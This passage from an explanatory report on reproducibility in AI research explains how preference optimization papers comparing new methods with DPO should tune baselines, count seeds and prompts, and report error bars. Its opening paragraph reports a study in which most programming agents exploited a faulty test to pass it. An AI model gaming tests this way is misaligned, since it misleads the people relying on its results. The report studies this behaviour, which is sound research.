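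Registration also doesn't make the results more general. About 80% of the 20,111 agents ran on a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and every task was a programming problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The 94% is therefore a poor estimate for AI agents in general.

Vaid tested how existing models behave and had no new training method to promote. Developers with a new training method to promote would need to register how they will tune the baseline as well as what they expect to find.

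## What should a preference optimization paper report?

A paper that claims an improvement over DPO should report how its authors tuned both methods, how much the gain varies between training runs, and the smallest gain the test could have detected. Conference checklists cover parts of this, but authors can complete them honestly and still compare a new method with a badly tuned baseline.

### What conferences require

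*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes the reproducibility programme that NeurIPS started in 2019. The organizers encouraged authors to release their code, required them to fill in a checklist, and invited outsiders to repeat experiments from accepted papers.

NeurIPS still requires authors to complete the checklist, but it does not enforce the practices on it. Under the rules reprinted in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), the conference rejects any paper that lacks the checklist and publishes the completed form with each accepted paper. Authors may answer "no" if they give a reason, and one suggested reason is that error bars would be "too computationally expensive". According to the copy in *FormCoach* (2025), a "no" is generally not grounds for rejection.

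Authors who report error bars must name the source of variation, such as random initialization, and say whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) contains this wording. An author who measures only the variation between test prompts can comply by saying so.

NLP conferences introduced their own checklist in 2020. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) lists the checklist's items, which include the range searched for each hyperparameter, the number of trials and how authors chose the best result. No item requires authors to give the baseline as many trials as the new method.

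### Whether checklists have changed anything

Magnusson and colleagues analysed 10,405 completed checklists. Authors reported eight of the ten items more often than a hand-checked sample of 50 earlier papers did, but the rates barely changed over the following year. Authors fill in these checklists themselves, so the real improvement is probably smaller. At NeurIPS in 2019, reviewers could confirm only 71.5% of authors' claims to have supplied code. Papers with a "yes" for every item were also accepted less often than the general trend predicted, perhaps because some authors ticked every box without checking.

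Magnusson and colleagues hoped that publishing checklist answers would make authors more careful. EMNLP, a leading language processing conference, published them in 2025. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) found that, in the main track, 44.9% of the justifications for answering "no" were empty, very brief or otherwise poor, and 6% of all checklists contained contradictions.

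*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) provides the longest record, using language models to examine 56,800 papers from five conferences. The share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. Much of this growth began before the first checklist. The share with open code rose by 4.2 percentage points a year before 2019 and by 5.8 points a year afterwards.

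Reporting of some details improved faster at NeurIPS after the conference introduced its checklist. The share of papers that described their hardware had been growing by 0.8 points a year, and then grew by 11.7 points a year. The share that described their experimental setup, which matters more for judging a tuned baseline, had been falling by 0.8 points a year and then rose by 3.1. At AAAI, another large conference, the share describing their setup had been rising by 3.2 points a year, but fell by 1.4 points a year after a checklist was introduced. Checklists may remind authors of things they would otherwise forget, but these figures don't separate that effect from the general move towards open research.

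Better documentation doesn't make a comparison fair. If a baseline was poorly tuned, outsiders who run the released code will get the same low score for it.

### Newer standards

REFORMS (2024) extends the idea with a checklist for scientists who use machine learning in their own fields, and BetterBench (2024) extends it to people who build benchmarks. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) calls REFORMS more comprehensive than any earlier checklist, but points out that someone who had invented their results could fill it in as easily as the NeurIPS form.

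A newer standard, STREAM, is voluntary and covers the reports that companies publish with new AI models. Its first version, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), has 28 criteria for tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied it to reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). Of the 23 criteria in their summary, eight were fully met by at least one report and seven were not met by any. All three reports came out before the standard, so these figures show how much room there was for improvement but don't measure compliance.

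OpenAI tested its o3 model on a version of a virology exam that required picking one correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. On the harder version that the exam's creators recommend, in which a model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A preference optimization paper that changes a public test's usual settings should therefore report the change and explain how it could affect the gap between methods.

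### How many prompts a 2-point gain needs

In a hypothetical paper, a team trains Qwen3-8B on UltraFeedback with a new loss function and calls the loss "better than DPO" in the abstract. On AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts, the new method has a win rate of 51% and DPO has 49%. The team tried 24 combinations of settings for its own method but only one for DPO, taken from an older paper. Each score comes from one training run.

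Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of prompts that such a comparison needs. Both models answer the same prompts, so the team can compare them prompt by prompt. If each result is a win (1) or a loss (0) and both win rates are near 50%, each result has a variance of 0.25. With a correlation ρ between the two models' results on the same prompt, the variance of the difference is

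$$V = 0.25 + 0.25 - 2\rho \times 0.25.$$

At a correlation of 0.5, $V$ is 0.25. The number of prompts needed to detect a gain δ is then

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\, V}{\delta^2}.$$

The value $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and $z_\beta$ is 0.84 for 80% power, which means that the test would detect a real gain of this size four times out of five. For a gain of 2 points,

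$$n = \frac{2.80^2 \times 0.25}{0.02^2} = 4{,}900.$$

Solving the same formula for δ gives the smallest gain that a test of fixed size can reliably detect:

$$\delta = 2.80\sqrt{\frac{V}{n}}$$

This is 4.9 points for AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts and 6.3 points for Arena-Hard's 500. If the new method were really 2 points better than DPO, the team would have had about a 20% chance of finding a significant difference on AlpacaEval 2. The measured gain would have had to be at least 3.5 points to be significant, so any significant result would have exaggerated the true gain.

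The number of prompts needed to detect a 2-point gain depends on how strongly the two models' results are correlated. If the models win and lose on mostly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.8, the comparison would need about 2,000 prompts, while uncorrelated results would need 9,800. The number also depends on how precise each score is. With Qu and colleagues' standard errors of 1.0 to 1.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 and a correlation of 0.5, it would be roughly 1,600 to 2,300, still two to three times as many prompts as the test has.

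Miller recommends publishing the difference between two models' scores, with its standard error and confidence interval, and the correlation between the scores. Readers who see only two separate scores can't calculate the more precise paired comparison. Miller also suggests sampling several answers to each question, which averages out some of the randomness in a model's output. In one example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

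### Why more prompts do not replace more seeds

Testing on more prompts gives a more precise score for one trained model, but it doesn't show how the score would change with a different training seed. When Li trained a three-billion-parameter model twice with DPO and changed only the seed, the two models solved 16.5% and 12.4% of the problems on GSM8K. Even with a longer test, DPO would have looked four points better in a paper that reported only the first run than in one that reported only the second.

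If τ is the standard deviation between seeds and each method has $S$ training runs, the standard error of the gain is approximately

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{V}{n} + \frac{2\tau^2}{S}}.$$

Adding prompts shrinks only the first term, which depends on $n$. The next table gives the smallest detectable gain, 2.80 times this standard error, for a seed standard deviation of 1 point and a correlation of 0.5.

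| Seeds per method | 805 prompts | 4,900 prompts | 8,100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

With one seed, the figure stays at or above 4.0 points however many prompts the team uses, and with 805 prompts, extra seeds soon stop helping. The team needs about ten seeds and 8,100 prompts to test its claim properly. It would also have to estimate the seed variation from its own runs, because the 1 point is an assumption. Resampling the test prompts can't provide this estimate, as Mahadik and colleagues note about their own single-seed results.

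### A better plan for the invented paper

The team should first tune DPO as carefully as its own method, since a poor choice of β could easily account for 2 points. For each method, it tries 16 random combinations of settings, with the same range of learning rates for both methods and a wide range for every other setting. To save time, it stops each run after 30% of training and finishes only the best four. This will usually keep good settings but may lose the best one, because Mahadik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.67 between the rankings of settings on chat tests at 30% of training and at the end for the eight-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback. If the best value is at the edge of the range, the team extends the range for that method and gives the other method the same number of extra trials.

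The paper chooses the settings on 1,000 development prompts that it never uses again. Picking the settings with the lowest loss on held-out training pairs takes less compute but works badly for DPO. In Mahadik and colleagues' experiments, settings picked this way fell short of the best settings on chat tests by an average of 62% of the gap between the best and worst.

The team then trains ten new models per method with the chosen settings, using seeds it did not use for tuning. It repeats the tuning on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B, with three final seeds per method, to see whether the result holds for another model family and another size.

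GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback, so a paper that trains on this dataset should use a judge from a different developer. A second judge should score the same saved answers. The paper should also report results on GSM8K, whose answers a program can check, to reveal any loss of mathematical ability that a chat test could miss. An appendix should list every training run and test, including the failures. The team should release its models to another group, which would write 2,000 new prompts and run the last comparison. Ideally, that group would also retrain DPO.

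Before opening the final prompts, the team registers a short plan:

- **Hypothesis:** the new method has a higher win rate than DPO on Qwen3-8B.
- **Main outcome:** the average difference in win rate across ten seeds per method, on 8,100 prompts that nobody used for training or tuning.
- **Fixed choices:** the final settings, the seeds, the opponent, and the judge's version and instructions.
- **Analysis:** a 95% confidence interval that includes variation between both prompts and seeds. All other tests are secondary.
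- **Rule for the claim:** "better" if the whole interval is above zero, "within 2 points" if it lies between −2 and 2, and "inconclusive" if neither applies.
- **Failed runs:** the team repeats a crashed run with the same seed and reports the crash. It keeps every completed run, however bad.

A team with one main outcome doesn't have to correct its main result for multiple tests, a step researchers often skip. In 168 papers from evolutionary computation, a neighbouring field, *Assessing Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (2026) found statistical tests in 49% but a correction for multiple tests in only 14%. The rule for the claim matches a STREAM criterion under which developers state what result would prove their conclusion wrong. None of the three company reports that Reed and colleagues examined did this concretely.

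### What the results allow the team to claim

The invented results could look like this. The intervals use the same assumptions as the table of detectable gains.

| Test | Seeds per method | Test items | DPO | New method | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, DPO untuned | 1 | 805 | 49.0 | 51.0 | +2.0 (−2.4 to 6.4) |
| Main test, Qwen3-8B | 10 | 8,100 | 50.6 | 51.1 | +0.5 (−0.9 to 1.9) |
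| Same answers, second judge | 10 | 8,100 | 49.9 | 50.1 | +0.2 (−1.2 to 1.6) |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 10 | 1,319 | 85.3 | 84.5 | −0.8 (−2.9 to 1.3) |
| AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 805 | 47.2 | 49.1 | +1.9 (−1.9 to 5.7) |
| AlpacaEval 2, Qwen3-4B | 3 | 805 | 48.8 | 48.2 | −0.6 (−4.4 to 3.2) |
| Outside group's prompts, Qwen3-8B | 10 | 2,000 | 51.0 | 51.3 | +0.3 (−2.1 to 2.7) |

The original interval was so wide that it allowed almost any conclusion. The main test narrows it enough to satisfy the registered rule for "within 2 points". The abstract could now replace "better than DPO" with "After equal tuning, our method's win rate on Qwen3-8B was within 2 points of DPO's." The team should add that its results for the other two models are inconclusive. With three seeds and 805 prompts, the 1.9-point difference on Llama could easily have arisen by chance, so the team shouldn't present it as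 a sign that the method suits that family.

This is less exciting than the first abstract but more useful to someone choosing a method. If the new loss needs less memory or is easier to tune, scoring within 2 points of DPO could be a good reason to use it.

### What the plan costs and what to keep first

Mahadik and colleagues' nine runs on Qwen3-8B with UltraFeedback took 169 GPU-hours to train and 86 to evaluate, or about 19 and 10 per run. Each run on the four-billion-parameter model took 8 hours to train. At these rates, training would take about 1,230 GPU-hours for the tuning and final runs on all three models. If evaluation adds the same proportion of time as it did on the 8B model, the total would be about 1,860 GPU-hours, or $5,600 at the $3 per GPU-hour that Li used.

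A commercial judge would add about $2,100 at AlpacaEval's original price of roughly $10 per 805 prompts. The whole plan would cost about $7,700, excluding labor and the outside group's costs. The original paper's 25 runs would have cost about $2,100, so the better version costs three to four times as much. The estimate is rough because prices change and longer answers cost more to judge.

A group without the resources for this should start with the steps that take little extra work. It can choose settings on prompts that aren't used in the final evaluation, list every run, publish the models' answers, and report paired confidence intervals that account for the correct source of variation. These steps don't remove every bias, but they let other people find the ones that remain.

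Tuning DPO should be the first major use of resources. An untuned baseline biases the comparison toward the new method, and more prompts or seeds won't correct that. With only 16 tuning runs, eight for each method are better than 15 for the new method and one for DPO.

The next priority is results from several seeds on one model, which matter more than results from a second model family. With only one run on each of two models, a group can't tell a real difference between the families from random variation in training. A test with checkable answers is also worth keeping because it needs no paid judge.

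The group can leave out the extra model sizes and families if it limits its claim to the model it used. It can leave the outside test to others if it releases its models. It can also leave out the second judge, because anyone with the saved answers can add one later.

A group could use only Qwen3-4B, try eight settings per method for 30% of training, finish the best two and then train five seeds of each. At Mahadik and colleagues' rates for that model, training and evaluation would take about 360 GPU-hours, or $1,100. Judging all ten final models on 4,900 prompts would add about $600. This smaller study would cost less than the original paper and could detect a gain of about 2.7 points. It could not confirm a 2-point gain, but it would probably show if such a gain came mainly from a poorly tuned baseline.
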